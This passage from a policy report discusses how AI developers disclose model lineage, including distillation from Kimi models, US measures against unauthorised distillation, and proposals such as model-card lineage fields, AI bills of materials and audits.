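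Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* shows how little such a document can reveal. Its nine short sections describe the company's "general practices, not specific to any single model", and none mentions Kimi. The company lists public data, data from partners, and "internally generated data, including synthetic data". The last section is a single sentence stating that the company generates and uses synthetic data.

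Yet readers learn more about Inkling's lineage from the company's public statement that it trained the model on Kimi K2.5's answers than from its legal disclosure. The two do not contradict each other. If the company ran Kimi's downloaded weights on its own computers, the answers were "internally generated", even though they came from another developer's model. A company that wanted to hide which model it had used could publish the same nine-section disclosure and say nothing elsewhere.

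Other companies' disclosures are similar. PYMNTS compared two, including Anthropic's, and found that neither company named any datasets or sources. Johnston argues that Anthropic and its peers do not seem to take the law seriously, and thinks that Claude wrote Anthropic's disclosure.

### Measures in Washington

The US government has focused on companies it accuses of distilling American models. CNAS describes two measures from April 2026. In a memorandum, NSTM-4, the White House found that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American systems, and announced plans to help American companies defend themselves and to hold the foreign companies accountable. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which would direct the government to identify, punish and deter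 unauthorised distillation.

CNAS defines unauthorised access to include getting around a provider's contractual controls. If lawmakers adopted that definition, breaching Anthropic's terms could become a national security matter for a developer that answers to a foreign adversary, but would remain a private dispute for an American startup. As CNAS describes them, neither the memorandum nor the bill would require an American company to tell its customers that it had built on a distilled model.

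OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in this debate because they sell closed models that compete with products built on Chinese open-weight models. Both have lobbied the US government for help in competing against large-scale distillation or Chinese open-weight models, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

The US government may find it easier to restrict the use of Kimi K3 than of earlier Kimi models, because K3's licence requires a large American host to have a contract with Moonshot. A company that only downloads weights has no dealings with their developer. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that such a download could count as an exempt transfer of "information", so it is unclear whether courts would let the government forbid it. Interconnected explains that the Commerce Department could more easily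 treat a hosting contract as a transaction with a foreign adversary and block it, and that sanctions on Moonshot would clearly cover it. The contracts also leave a record of who offers K3, whereas there was no such record of Airbnb's use of Qwen.

Government buyers could require more disclosure than the law does, since any buyer can make it a condition of sale. Without such a condition, a rule that kept Chinese models out of government contracts would be hard to apply. The rule would also have to specify how far back in a model's lineage it applies. A ban on Chinese base models would exclude Composer 2.5 but allow a product built on Inkling, while a ban on any Chinese model in the lineage would exclude both. The broader ban might also exclude products built on Meta's Muse Spark, if Bloomberg's report that Meta distilled Qwen is correct.

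### Records that would make lineage visible

The simplest proposal is a lineage entry in the *model card*, the document that many developers publish with a model. The entry would name the base model and its version, the models that wrote training answers, and the models that graded the new model's attempts. It would need to distinguish "none" from "unknown" and "withheld". The public database behind the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* page has a field for base models, but its value is "(undefined)", which could mean any of the three.

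An *AI bill of materials* would put the same information in a standard format that a buyer's software could read. Tenet's would list Kimi K3 as the base and Kimi K2.6 as a grader. Composer 2.5's would list Kimi K2.5 as the base and leave the teachers blank, since *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Cursor has not disclosed its additional training data. A company could also include a *hash* of the base's files, a short code calculated from their contents. Anyone could then download the base and confirm which version the company meant, but the hash could not prove that the company had used it.

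An auditor could check that claim with the weight comparison described earlier. The European Commission already has the power to request information from providers and evaluate their models, and it must keep trade secrets confidential. Such an audit could show that a model derives from a particular base, or from none of the bases the auditor tried, but it could not rule out distillation.

Upstream developers could keep the ordered record of training data that the training-order test needs. To convince outsiders of a result, Moonshot could publish a hash of its record when it releases a model and show the record to an auditor if a dispute arises. The auditor could then use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the order since the release. The same method would work equally well for an American developer that suspected a Chinese company of using its open weights.

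### Should disclosure be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory disclosure is that companies have good commercial reasons to stay silent. VentureBeat infers that Cursor, then valued at nearly $30 billion, wanted investors to see it as a research company, and that a Chinese base model was politically awkward. A company that discloses voluntarily accepts both disadvantages while its competitors avoid them. A general rule would put them all in the same position. It would also give governments better information. Meinhardt and her co-authors want policy on Chinese open models to rest on a detailed understanding of how people use them, which governments cannot get if companies hide the models inside other products.

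Companies may object that their sources are trade secrets. Open Future (2024), a European advocacy group, argues that trade secrets should not be a "blanket justification" for withholding information about training data when there are legitimate reasons to publish it. The Commission tried to balance these interests by requiring companies to name source models but not to disclose the exact mix of data. The secrecy argument is weak for a base model. Cursor's competitors can also download Kimi K2.5, but they cannot copy Cursor's training. The argument is stronger for models used as teachers and graders, because a company may have run expensive experiments to learn which model teaches a skill best. In those cases, a confidential report to a regulator might be enough.

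Another fear is that customers would judge products by where their base model came from. Some would probably reject any Chinese model, even one that had passed every test they cared about. A disclosure rule that covered base models from every country would not remove this prejudice, but it would treat companies equally. Naming the exact version would help, because customers could then look up that model's test results instead of guessing from its country of origin. Staying silent doesn't reliably avoid the problem. Cursor had to explain both its choice of a Chinese model and its failure to mention it.

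A more serious problem is that dishonest companies could lie, so the rule would hurt honest ones most. Weight audits and statistical tests would make it risky to lie about base models, but there is often no good way to check claims about teacher models. A false written statement would also be easier to punish than silence. A law could reasonably require every company to name its base model and ask it to report only the teachers it knowingly used.

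That limit would also reduce the burden on small firms, which cannot trace every chatbot answer in the web text they use. Naming a base takes hardly any work. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5*, the page offering Moonshot's model to developers, states that NVIDIA did not develop the model, links to the original model card and names the licence. The EU already requires less of smaller companies, which have to list only the top 5% of the websites they collected text from, or 1,000 sites if that is fewer, while larger companies must list the top 10%. The one-third rule could be harder on small firms, because a firm that modifies a small model can cross the threshold with very little compute. The Commission replies that modifying a small model also takes less compute, so a relative threshold treats models of all sizes alike.
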